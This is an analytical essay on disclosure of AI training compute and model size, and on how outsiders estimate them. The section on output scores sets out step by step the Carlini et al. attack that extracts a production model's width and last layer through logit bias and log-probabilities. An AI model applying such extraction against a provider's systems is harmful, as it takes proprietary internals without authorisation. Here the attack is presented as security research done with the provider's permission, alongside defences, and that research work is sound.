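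A similar argument applies to parameter counts. Two models of the same size can differ greatly if one has had much more reinforcement learning. They can also use very different amounts of computation to answer a question. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^14 FLOP to write a 1,000-token answer, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token. If it first writes 49,000 tokens of reasoning, it needs about 10^16 FLOP, fifty times as much. Shen and colleagues describe systems that generate a series of answers and use a second model or a proof checker to give feedback on them. A reader can infer little about how well such a system performs from the first model's parameter count.

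All of this is true, and it is a good reason not to judge how dangerous a model is from its size or training compute alone, but it is a weak reason to withhold the figures. A verifier checking a data centre's activity still needs an accurate FLOP total, whether or not that total predicts test scores. If pretraining figures now leave out too much, developers could add figures for post-training and for computation at run time.

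### Ranges, delayed publication and confidential reporting

Developers have options between publishing everything at once and publishing nothing. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, recommend that companies first ask who will use a report and for what decision. Investors, governments, campaigners and researchers need different information, and one document may not serve them all. This advice fits parameter, compute and token figures well, though the paper doesn't discuss them.

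A range for training compute would be enough for a reader who only wants to know which legal threshold a model has passed. If a developer said training took between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, a rival assuming 20 to 200 tokens per parameter could conclude only that the model had between 91 billion and 913 billion active parameters. If the developer also gave the parameter count as a tenfold range, the implied number of tokens could vary by a factor of 100, so the two ranges would reveal little about the training recipe.

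The same vagueness makes a range nearly useless for accounting. A developer that declared 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP for a run of 2 × 10^25 could do another 6 × 10^25 FLOP of undeclared training without contradicting its statement. Ranges also tend to widen when companies lobby over them. Shen and colleagues describe how California's lawmakers, facing objections about competition and trade secrets, weakened the required "description" of datasets to a "high-level summary" and accepted general ranges for the number of data points.

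Delayed publication addresses the competition argument more directly, because a training recipe loses value as methods improve. More than three years after GPT-4's release, it's hard to see what a competitor would gain from its true figures. Delayed publication would also suit researchers who calibrate estimation methods, since they need exact figures for some closed models but not necessarily for the newest ones.

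A developer that delays publishing a figure needs to set a date, or outsiders can't distinguish the delay from a refusal. It also needs a way to show that it hasn't changed the figure in the meantime. It could publish a cryptographic commitment when it releases the model, which is a code calculated from the figure and a long random number. Nobody can work out the figure from the code alone, but once the developer publishes the figure and the random number, anyone can check that they match the code. Shen and colleagues suggest research on similar commitments for whole datasets.

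Confidential reporting can give a regulator the exact figures immediately while keeping them from rivals and data poisoners, unless someone leaks them. This answers most of the developers' objections. But researchers can't use confidential figures for calibration, and the regulator may not be able to check them. Shen and colleagues doubt that US agencies currently have enough AI experts to verify even data summaries. It also matters who chooses the recipient, and OpenAI kept that choice for itself with GPT-4's details.

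A developer could combine all three by giving a regulator the exact compute total at release, publishing a range the same day, and publishing the exact figure two years later. None of the competition, safety or security arguments above seems strong enough to rule that out.

### "Three Disclosure Fallacies"

Some people who favour transparency raise a different objection. In a January 2026 paper subtitled "Three Disclosure Fallacies", Shen and colleagues argue that laws requiring developers to publish information about training data may not achieve their aims. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote the paper, also worked on the transparency index.

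Shen and colleagues call the first problem a specification gap, where the law requires information that doesn't serve its stated purpose. A novelist who wants to know whether a developer used her book can't tell from a summary that mentions "publicly available data". She needs what they call membership access, a service that reports whether a given document is in the training data. No current policy they examined requires this. Someone who wants to check whether the data represents a population fairly needs a large random sample or the whole dataset.

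The enforcement gap is the difference between what a law requires and what anyone checks. Shen and colleagues cite American food labels as a cautionary example. In 1994, the Food and Drug Administration tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. California's data law names no agency to enforce it, and violations can bring civil penalties of up to $2,500 each. A developer that fears a copyright suit as large as the one against Anthropic might rationally withhold the information and risk the penalty.

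The impact gap is the possibility that even accurate information changes nothing. Customers can't choose a model with better data practices if every good model learned from most of the internet. Companies may also respond by disclosing too much. After the United States required food labels to list sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because companies were less likely to be penalized for listing it unnecessarily than for leaving it out. An AI developer could similarly list thousands of sources without showing which ones mattered.

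These criticisms apply unevenly to the three figures. For training compute, the specification gap is small, because a FLOP total is the right figure to ask for if the aim is to find out whether a model exceeded 10^25 FLOP. The impact gap is also smaller, because verifiers and researchers would use the number, and ordinary customers wouldn't have to understand it. Shen and colleagues themselves recommend designing disclosures for intermediaries such as journalists, academics and non-profits.

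The enforcement gap remains because outsiders can directly check only one of the three figures, the size of an open-weight model. Shen and colleagues advise lawmakers not to require unverifiable disclosures unless they also create the means to check them.

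## Epoch AI's estimates of undisclosed training compute

When a developer publishes no figures on a model's training, outsiders have to estimate them. Epoch AI, whose database covers more than 3,700 models, does much of this work. Its estimates range from near-certain to little more than informed guesses.

### Three ways to make an estimate

Epoch AI prefers to calculate training compute from the model's size and the amount of training data. If it lacks those figures, it uses the chips and the training time. As a last resort, it infers compute from the model's scores on benchmarks (standard tests of ability).

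The benchmark method starts with models whose training compute is public. For each test, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve that relates compute to score. A simple curve of this kind is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(log₁₀C − m))),

where C is training compute, m sets where the score reaches 50%, and k sets how steeply it rises. Epoch then uses the curve in reverse, looking up how much compute corresponds to the closed model's score. It repeats this for every available test and takes the median.

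The method works badly when a model's score on a test is close to 100%, because the curve is almost flat there. If k is 2, a rise in score from 50% to 55% implies 1.26 times as much compute, while a rise from 90% to 95% implies 2.4 times as much.

It also assumes that the closed developer's methods are about as efficient as those behind the models used to fit the curve. To make this more plausible, Epoch AI left out models less efficient than Meta's Llama 3 family. It tested the method by removing models with known compute, one or more at a time, and estimating their compute from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.

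Errors of that size can put a model on the wrong side of a regulatory threshold. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the method's estimate was 1.5 × 10^25, above the European threshold of 10^25. The published examples are all open-weight models, so they can't be used to check whether the method is less accurate for closed ones.

Epoch doesn't use this method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, because they do extra computation while answering, which raises their scores without additional training. Epoch's mid-2025 list of 33 models probably trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has no numerical estimate for eight of them, including o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch included these eight because they performed well and their developers had enough chips.

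### What the confidence grades allow

Epoch AI grades its estimates "Confident", "Likely" or "Speculative", meaning accurate to within a factor of about 3, 10 or 30 in either direction. Epoch has defined these ranges as 90% confidence intervals since June 2024, according to its *Changelog*, so about one true value in ten will fall outside the stated range even if Epoch judges its uncertainty perfectly.

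An estimate can still earn the top grade if only utilisation is missing, since the usual range of 30–50% leaves little room for error. Epoch AI gives MedBERT, a medical language model, as an example of the middle grade. Its developers reported running one chip for a week but didn't report the number format, and the choice of format could change the compute estimate by a factor of four. Estimates that rely on plausible guesses about both hardware and training time usually get the lowest grade.

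Epoch's documentation uses GPT-4 as its example of a speculative estimate. Its list of models above 10^25 FLOP uses different labels and puts GPT-4 in the middle category, "low-precision". The two pages therefore imply different margins of error for the estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, a factor of 10 on one and a factor of 30 on the other.

The table gives some of the entries from that list.

| Model | Estimated FLOP | Label | Main evidence |
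|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | High-precision | Published size and token count |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low-precision | Secondhand reports of chips and training time |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 | Low-precision | Benchmark scores and some hardware details |
| Inflection-2.5 | 1.0 × 10^25 | Low-precision | Developer's comparison with GPT-4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | Low-precision | Anthropic's remark about cost |
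| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low-precision | Benchmark scores |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative | Comparison with smaller Claude models |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | High-precision | Training time, chips and statements by xAI and Elon Musk |

### Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra

Llama 3.1 405B's training compute is easy to estimate because Meta published the model's size and token count. The rule of thumb reproduces Meta's own total, and the detailed count by Erben and colleagues was only slightly higher. The top grade's factor of 3, which would allow anything from 1.3 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, is therefore far too wide for this entry.

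For GPT-4, Epoch had to rely on reports about the hardware. The news site Transformer cites leaked data, analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which suggest that OpenAI used around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a peak speed of 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Over 95 days, 25,000 of them could perform at most

25,000 × 95 × 86,400 × 3.12 × 10^14 ≈ 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

Epoch's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP would then imply 33% utilisation, which is normal. Varying the training time from 90 to 100 days and utilisation from 30% to 50% gives a range of 1.8 × 10^25 to 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Most of the uncertainty is about whether the leak is accurate. If it is, GPT-4 almost certainly passed 10^25 FLOP and stayed well below 10^26.

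An error in Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 also affects its estimates for other models. Inflection AI said it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP based on Epoch's GPT-4 estimate. Epoch raised this to 10^25 because the company's previous, weaker model had used that much. If GPT-4 used 3 × 10^25 FLOP, Inflection-2.5 used 1.2 × 10^25 and the adjustment was unnecessary.

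For Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Google named the type of chip, its TPU v4, but not how many it used or for how long. At 40% utilisation, 50,000 of these chips would need about 105 days to perform 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and 25,000 would need 210 days. The chip type alone isn't enough to calculate the total compute, so Epoch AI combined an estimate based on hardware details with one based on benchmark scores. Combining them helps because a wrong guess about the number of chips doesn't affect the benchmark-based estimate.

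Researchers studying how test scores depend on compute can't include a model whose compute Epoch AI inferred from its scores. Epoch AI records the method used for each estimate so that researchers can filter these models out.

### Two answers for GPT-4.5

Epoch AI's work on GPT-4.5 shows how much the results of two reasonable methods can differ. Epoch estimated the model's training compute at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP from its benchmark scores. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch estimated that OpenAI had trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona.

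Epoch used these hardware figures to calculate cost, but at 40% utilisation they also imply total training compute of between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP, two to nine times the benchmark estimate. The extremes are unlikely because they combine the lowest chip count with the shortest training time and the highest with the longest. Even so, the entire range is above 10^26 FLOP, while the benchmark estimate for GPT-4.5 is below it.

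The chips may have achieved lower utilisation or spent some of the time on other work. GPT-4.5 may also have performed worse than its compute would predict, in which case the benchmark method would underestimate its training compute.

Hardware evidence may become harder to use as data centres grow. Lee (2025) estimated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could complete 23 GPT-4-sized training runs each month. An outsider who knew only that a developer had used the site for a month couldn't tell whether the developer had trained one very large model or many smaller ones.

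### Why Epoch thinks GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

Before GPT-5, OpenAI had increased training compute by around 100 times with each full generation of GPT. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 broke this pattern and probably used less than GPT-4.5. Epoch bases the argument on OpenAI's incentives and gives no FLOP figure for GPT-5.

Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Then they found ways to train reasoning models that made extra post-training much more valuable. Epoch estimates that these techniques could cut the pretraining needed for a given level of performance to roughly a tenth. In its example, a developer that once needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could get the same result with $20 million of pretraining and the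 same amount of post-training.

OpenAI could also have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments, post-training data and time. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been expecting GPT-5 since 2023. Epoch concludes that OpenAI did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model and released the result.

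This account is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial. Epoch acknowledges that the tenfold saving is estimated from limited data and varies between tests. The conclusion also depends on counting only the final training run. Epoch thinks OpenAI probably used more compute in total to develop GPT-5, because OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

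Counting the compute behind synthetic data could reverse the comparison. Epoch asks whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote some of its training text. If OpenAI had used GPT-4.5 to write text for GPT-5, and Epoch counted GPT-4.5's training compute towards GPT-5's total, GPT-5's total would necessarily be higher than GPT-4.5's.

Epoch expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs and thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models without publishing their training compute, so outsiders can't check the prediction.

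### Half the models have no estimate

By December 2026, Epoch had no estimate for most of the newest leading models. That month, Hannah Ritchie, a researcher at the website Our World in Data, found that half of the notable models had no compute estimate (*AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, 2026). On a timeline of the leading models, none had a figure reported by its developer, and almost none from the past year had even a rough outside estimate.

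Even for 2023, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) had compute figures for only 44 of the 70 notable base models it counted. It also projected that about 30 notable models would pass 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. With so many recent figures missing, it will be hard to tell which projection was closest.

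Ritchie was summarising *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Bachler et al., 2026), an article she had written with two colleagues. It argues that developers should have to publish training compute because nobody can otherwise tell what is driving AI progress. Developers can improve their models by using more compute or by finding better methods, which the article calls "know-how". More compute requires chip factories, power plants and grid connections, which can take years to build. Better methods don't face the same limits, so if they account for most of the progress, governments may have much less time to react.

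Compute estimates are needed to tell how much of a model's improvement came from better methods rather than more compute. Suppose a new model performs as well as its predecessor would have with 30 times the training compute. If the developer used ten times as much compute, better methods account for a factor of 3, but if it used no more than before, they account for the full factor of 30. When each model's compute estimate could be off by a factor of 3, the ratio between them could be off by a factor of 9, which is nearly the tenfold difference between these two cases.

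Epoch AI's benchmark method uses higher scores as evidence of more training compute, so a developer that improves only its training methods will appear to have used more compute. Epoch AI declined to use the method on Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason.

### What Anthropic's upper limit adds

A few days before the Our World in Data article appeared, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute used to train the company's models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP, and many took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. backslashN (2026) adds in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the 10^26 FLOP limit includes post-training.

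That is less than five times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, a far weaker model from 2023. If both figures are right, larger training runs can explain only a modest part of the improvement, and better data and methods must explain much of the rest. But if GPT-4 took a tenth as much compute as Epoch estimates, the increase could be almost fiftyfold.

The announcement also gave outside estimators a rare chance to check their estimates. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 series took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP to pretrain. He now suggests about 450 billion active parameters instead of 650 billion, and 60 training tokens per parameter instead of 120, which implies 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP, about a quarter of his earlier guess. Nesov also notes that McCandlish said "most", so Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have exceeded 10^26.

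Epoch's estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4 may also be too high, but McCandlish's statement doesn't settle the question because Anthropic released the model in 2025.

### Would published figures be comparable?

Kevin Lacker, a reader commenting on Ritchie's article, objected that companies count FLOP in different ways, so their figures wouldn't be consistent. He added that a FLOP on an old A100 isn't worth the same as one on Nvidia's newer systems.

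Lacker has a point about both. Epoch AI, for example, doesn't adjust for number format, so it counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. Companies could also disagree about what to include. Judging by OpenAI's spending in 2024, counting experiments as well as the final run could raise a total about tenfold.

But many other differences are small compared with the errors in outside estimates. The rule of thumb gave a figure only about 11% below DeepSeek's own count for V3, while a speculative estimate can be off by a factor of 30. Companies could deal with most of the problem by stating what they counted and which number format they used. Even without a common standard, a company that counted the same way each year would show how its own training runs were growing.

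### How the errors affect legal thresholds

The table shows the range that each confidence grade would allow for a closed model with an estimate of 4 × 10^25 FLOP. This estimate is between the legal thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 and close to Epoch's figures for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The last two columns assume that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with 90% of true values inside the range.

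| Possible error | Lowest value | Highest value | Chance of exceeding 10^25 | Chance of exceeding 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 98% | 9% |
| Factor of 10 | 4 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^26 | 84% | 26% |
| Factor of 30 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^27 | 75% | 33% |

With a factor of 30, the range covers both thresholds and extends well beyond them. A regulator that assumed every such model was above 10^25 would be wrong about one in four of them. That assumption might be good enough for deciding which developers to question first, but it would be a poor basis for fining them.

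Many models are close enough to a threshold for this to matter. Epoch AI thought 33 models had passed 10^25 FLOP, and it couldn't confidently rule out another 22 that it believed were below that threshold.

A developer can resolve some of these cases without revealing an exact figure. McCandlish's statement puts most of the 2026 Claude models below 10^26 with more confidence than any outside estimate could. But it doesn't show which of them are above 10^25, and because he didn't name the models, outsiders can't be sure that any particular one is below 10^26.

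## Estimating a closed model's size from its outputs and price

Outsiders also try to estimate how many parameters a closed model has. One method uses the model's outputs to measure part of it exactly. Two others roughly estimate the size of the whole model, one from its price and speed and the other from how many obscure facts it can recall.

### Width from output scores

A language model picks each token by calculating a score for every token in its vocabulary, which in GPT-4's case has about 100,000 tokens. The last layer calculates these scores from a much shorter list of numbers, whose length is the model's width. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that anyone who collects enough scores can work out the width.

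The last layer multiplies the short list by a fixed grid of numbers:

z = W × h,

where h is the short list, z is the list of scores, and W is the grid, with one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each number in h. Every list of scores is therefore a weighted sum of the columns of W. If the vocabulary had three tokens and the width were 2, each list of scores would be a point in three-dimensional space, but all the points would lie on one plane. Two independent lists would fix the plane, and every later list would be a combination of those two. In a model with a width of 4,096, the same thing happens after 4,096 independent lists.

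An investigator can therefore send many random prompts and count how many of the returned lists are independent. Rounding errors stop any list from being an exact combination of the others, so Carlini and colleagues instead calculated singular values, which measure how much the lists vary in each independent direction, and looked for a sharp drop. Their estimates were within one of the true width for five of the six open models they tested. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768, and found that the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

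Closed providers didn't show customers the full list of scores. OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the five likeliest tokens, but it also let customers add a bias to the scores of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues added a large bias B to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five alongside the token that was already likeliest. If y is the log-probability that the interface returns, i is one of the four tokens and R is the likeliest token, then

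z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B.

They only had to repeat this until they had scores for slightly more tokens than the model's width, not the whole vocabulary. For a width of 1,024, that means about a thousand scores for each of about a thousand prompts, or roughly a million scores.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried the method on five of its models. It gave widths of 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, for $1 or $2 each. Running it on two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right, but asked the researchers not to publish the ones for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers also recovered the whole last layer of ada and babbage, apart from an unknown mathematical transformation, but saw no obvious way to extend the method to other layers.

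Carlini and colleagues note that Finlayson and colleagues found the same vulnerability at about the same time. OpenAI and Google have since changed their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes another defence, which alters the scores so that outsiders can't estimate the model's width but the model stays useful.

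A developer could fake the width that outsiders estimate from a model's outputs. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024 by adding random numbers to its final hidden vector and matching columns to its output matrix, with little effect on its predictions.

Even a correct width isn't enough to calculate the parameter count. A standard dense model has about 12 × layers × width² parameters. This gives 174 billion for GPT-3, which has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, but a model of the same width with 48 layers would have half as many. For a mixture of experts, width is an even weaker guide, because the developer can add experts without changing it. Xiaomi's larger model, for example, is half as wide as GPT-3 but has almost six times as many parameters.

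### Price and speed

A larger model generally costs more to run and generates text more slowly on the same chips. In December 2024, Erdil used these relationships to estimate the size of GPT-4o in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, written for Epoch AI.

OpenAI was then charging $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4, $30 for GPT-4 Turbo and $10 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o generated 100–150 tokens per second for each user, compared with about 55 at most for GPT-4 Turbo.

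Erdil compared these figures with an internal Epoch AI model of the cost of running GPT-4, and scaled-down versions of it, on Nvidia H200 chips at $3 an hour each. At $10 per million output tokens, a chip would have to generate about 83 tokens per second across all its users to cover that cost. If OpenAI charged twice its costs, the chip must have generated about 167 tokens per second. A smaller model can reach a higher rate more easily, so assuming a higher markup leads to a smaller size estimate.

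Erdil estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters, about an eighth of the 1.8 trillion he assumed for GPT-4, and warned that the figure could easily be off by a factor of 2. Such strong performance from a model that small was at least plausible, since Llama 3.3 70B and the 123-billion-parameter Mistral Large 2 already beat the original GPT-4 on benchmarks overall.

Besides the markup, the estimate depends on the model's design and how OpenAI ran it. Erdil assumed that GPT-4o was a smaller version of GPT-4. If GPT-4o used a smaller share of its parameters for each token than GPT-4 did, it could have had more parameters than estimated and still been as fast and cheap. OpenAI may also have used different chips or stored the parameters in a more compact format.

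Erdil's guess of 400 billion parameters for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is weaker. Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens and served the model at about 60 tokens per second. Erdil thought a very efficient provider might just break even running the original GPT-4 at that price and speed, so his case for a smaller model depends mostly on his assumption that Anthropic charged a significant markup.

These estimates describe the market in late 2024, and their prices and chip costs don't apply to a model released in 2026. Erdil also estimated a roughly 80% chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4. The sizes of those models are unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether he was right.

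### Recalling obscure facts

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, by Bojie Li of the start-up Pine AI, estimates the size of closed models from the obscure facts they can recall. Developers can improve a small model's reasoning with better training, but a model can't work out by reasoning that the State Polytechnic of Indramayu was founded in 2014. It has to store that fact in its parameters.

Li wrote 1,400 questions, partly with AI and partly from databases, and sorted them into seven tiers of difficulty. The easiest tier includes the capital of Norway, and the hardest asks which country contains a mountain called Tadekho Hill (Canada). Li then fitted a line to the scores of open-weight models:

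A = α × log₁₀(N) + β,

where A is the average score over the seven tiers and N is the total number of parameters. Total parameters predicted the scores of mixture-of-experts models much better than active parameters did, presumably because any expert can store facts. The result therefore can't be used in the rule of thumb for training compute, which needs the active count.

In the first version of the paper, Li fitted a line to the scores of 89 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. The score rose by 14.7 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, and the line explained 92% of the variation in scores. When Li estimated each model's size using a line fitted to the other 88, the median error was a factor of 1.6, and 88% of the estimates were within a factor of 3 of the actual size.

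Li then used the same line to estimate the sizes of closed models, and got 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5, 5.3 trillion for Claude Opus 4.6 and 720 billion for GPT-4o. Each 90% range runs from a third of the estimate to three times the estimate. One extra percentage point in a model's score raises its estimated size by 17%.

Li describes the method as setting a lower bound on size, because each parameter can hold only about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge. This bound is extremely weak on its own. Li estimates that a founding year contains about 9 bits of information, so at 2 bits per parameter, 1,400 such answers would fit in about 6,300 parameters. A high score suggests trillions of parameters only if the closed model has also stored a vast number of other facts, as high-scoring open-weight models have. The estimates therefore depend on the comparison with open-weight models rather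 than on the theoretical limit.

### The critique and Li's revision

In the LessWrong post *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Benjamin and Lawrence reran Li's code and found two problems that greatly affected the estimates.

One was in the scoring, which gave a point for a correct answer, nothing for a refusal and minus one for a wrong answer. Small models tend to guess, so they often had negative scores on the harder tiers. Li wrote that the paper kept these negative scores, but the code replaced them with zero. This raised the average score from about −0.39 to 0.05 for models with under a billion parameters, but only from 0.51 to 0.57 for models with over 500 billion.

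Replacing negative scores with zero made the line too flat. Without that step, a tenfold increase in size corresponds to a score about 28 percentage points higher, instead of 14.7. If a closed model scores 10 points more than an open one, its estimated size is 4.8 times the open model's using the flatter line and 2.3 times using the steeper one.

Benjamin and Lawrence also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of those about computer scientists, many of whom share a name with another researcher. One question was which country contains Cape Simpson. The expected answer was Greenland, but Alaska and Antarctica also have Cape Simpsons.

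Li revised the paper in response. The new version cleans up the questions and no longer deducts points for wrong answers, so scores can't be negative. The table compares the estimates, with 90% ranges in brackets. The revised figure for GPT-4o is calculated from its new score of 65.4% and the new line.

| Model | First version | Benjamin and Lawrence | Revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7 trillion (3.2–28.7) | 1.5 trillion (0.3–8.3) | 4.7 trillion (1.5–15.1) |
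| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.3 trillion (1.8–15.6) | 1.4 trillion (0.2–8.0) | 1.6 trillion (0.5–5.1) |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 trillion (0.24–2.1) | – | 0.39 trillion (0.12–1.2) |

Benjamin and Lawrence don't believe their own estimate of 1.5 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. They offer it as evidence that the method is too sensitive to choices like these. They still think the basic idea is sound, and the link between size and score among open-weight models held in all their tests.

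Li's revision is a reasonable answer to the scoring problem. Li retested the old penalty on the cleaned questions and got 4.9 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 with negative scores set to zero and 1.5 trillion with them kept, which supports the critics' diagnosis. Dropping the penalty removes the choice of whether to set negative scores to zero. It also predicts the sizes of open-weight models better than keeping negative scores, with a 90% range of a factor of 3.2 instead of 5.4.

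But when wrong answers aren't penalized, a model that guesses has an advantage over one that admits it doesn't know. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, only 51.1%. On the revised line, those scores correspond to about 1.1 trillion and 49 billion parameters, but Anthropic is unlikely to have made its model 22 times smaller. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused to answer 15% of fifth-tier questions and Sonnet 4 refused 85%, and Li attributes most of the difference in scores to this difference in refusals.

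The estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 likewise ranges from 538 billion parameters with no penalty to 1.5 trillion with a heavy one. For models that often refuse, Li treats the estimates as lower bounds.

### Two estimates for GPT-4o

Erdil estimates that GPT-4o has 200 billion parameters. Li's first version put the number at 720 billion, 3.6 times Erdil's estimate. Erdil's margin of error spans 100–400 billion and Li's spans 241 billion to 2.1 trillion, so both ranges can be right only if GPT-4o has between 241 and 400 billion parameters. Li's revised line gives about 390 billion, roughly twice Erdil's figure.

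Erdil's and Li's estimates still differ on the size of GPT-4o relative to GPT-4. Erdil thought GPT-4o was about an eighth of the size. Li's first version estimated 666 billion parameters for GPT-4 and slightly more for GPT-4o. Li's revised line implies about 620 billion for GPT-4 and a little over three fifths of that for GPT-4o.

GPT-4 may have stored fewer facts than its size allowed. Erdil explains that after GPT-4, developers began training smaller models on more text, which could have let GPT-4o recall nearly as much with far fewer parameters. Li found no sign that newer open-weight models store more facts per parameter than older ones of the same size, but the oldest model in that comparison was released in September 2023, six months after GPT-4.

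If OpenAI published the size of either model, outsiders could test both methods.

### Calibrating on open-weight models

Carlini and colleagues' method calculates a model's width algebraically, so it needs no models of known size. Li's method cannot work without them, and developers have disclosed the sizes of hardly any closed frontier models since 2022.

The largest open-weight model in the set, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, and Li had only two sizes of a trillion or more. The revised estimate for GPT-5.5 is about three times the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the first estimate was six times its size. Li acknowledges that the uncertainty at these sizes is greater than the stated ranges suggest.

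The sixth tier of questions may have distorted GPT-5.5's size estimate. In the first version, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 1.0% on that tier and GPT-5.5 scored 38.5%. Larger open-weight models did hardly any better on it than smaller ones, so the calibration set couldn't show how many extra parameters such a lead implied. But the lead added 5.4 points to GPT-5.5's average, which multiplied its estimated size by 2.3. The gap is smaller under the revised scoring, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 46% in its reasoning mode and GPT-5.5 at 67%.

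Training also affects how many facts a model can recall, and a closed developer may use text that open-weight developers don't have. Even for open-weight models, some estimates are far off. The revised line gives 1.5 trillion parameters for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it gives 2.2 trillion in reasoning mode and 181 billion otherwise, though both modes use the same parameters.

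Li left some open-weight models out of the original fit because they refused too many questions or because post-training had damaged their recall. Excluding them makes sense for fitting a line, but it makes the line look more reliable than it would be for a new model.

Unofficial parameter counts allow a rough check of the method's estimates for closed models. The revised line implies about 2 trillion parameters each for Grok 3 and Grok 4, compared with Musk's figure of 3 trillion. For GPT-4, it implies about a third of the 1.8 trillion that Erdil assumed. If the unofficial figures are right, these estimates are too low but within the method's error factor of 3.2.

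That is mildly encouraging, but two unofficial figures aren't enough to show how accurate the method is for closed models in general. Developers could help without publishing anything, as OpenAI did when it privately confirmed the widths that Carlini and colleagues had found. If several developers told Li how far off the estimates for their models were, Li could publish the typical error without revealing any model's size.

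## What European and US law requires developers to report, publicly and in confidence

The EU's AI Act requires developers to record a model's parameter count, training compute and amount of training data, which Epoch AI and Li have to estimate. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand this record. Of these figures, developers must publish only the amount of data, in bands so wide that a very small model and a flagship can fall in the same one. American law requires much less. Neither California nor New York makes developers publish a model's size or compute, and the federal reporting requirement ended in January 2025.

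### The European documentation

The AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including American and Chinese ones. The European Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text, according to its *General FAQ*. By the rule of thumb, a model with 1 billion parameters reaches that threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens, so the duties also apply to models far smaller than those at the frontier.

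Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers to prepare two sets of documents. One is for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Under *Annex XI*, this set must include the number of parameters and data points, the computational resources used, the training time and the energy consumption. The other set is for customers that build the model into their own products. Under *Annex XII*, they receive the number of parameters and the type and origin of the data, but not the compute used or the amount of data.

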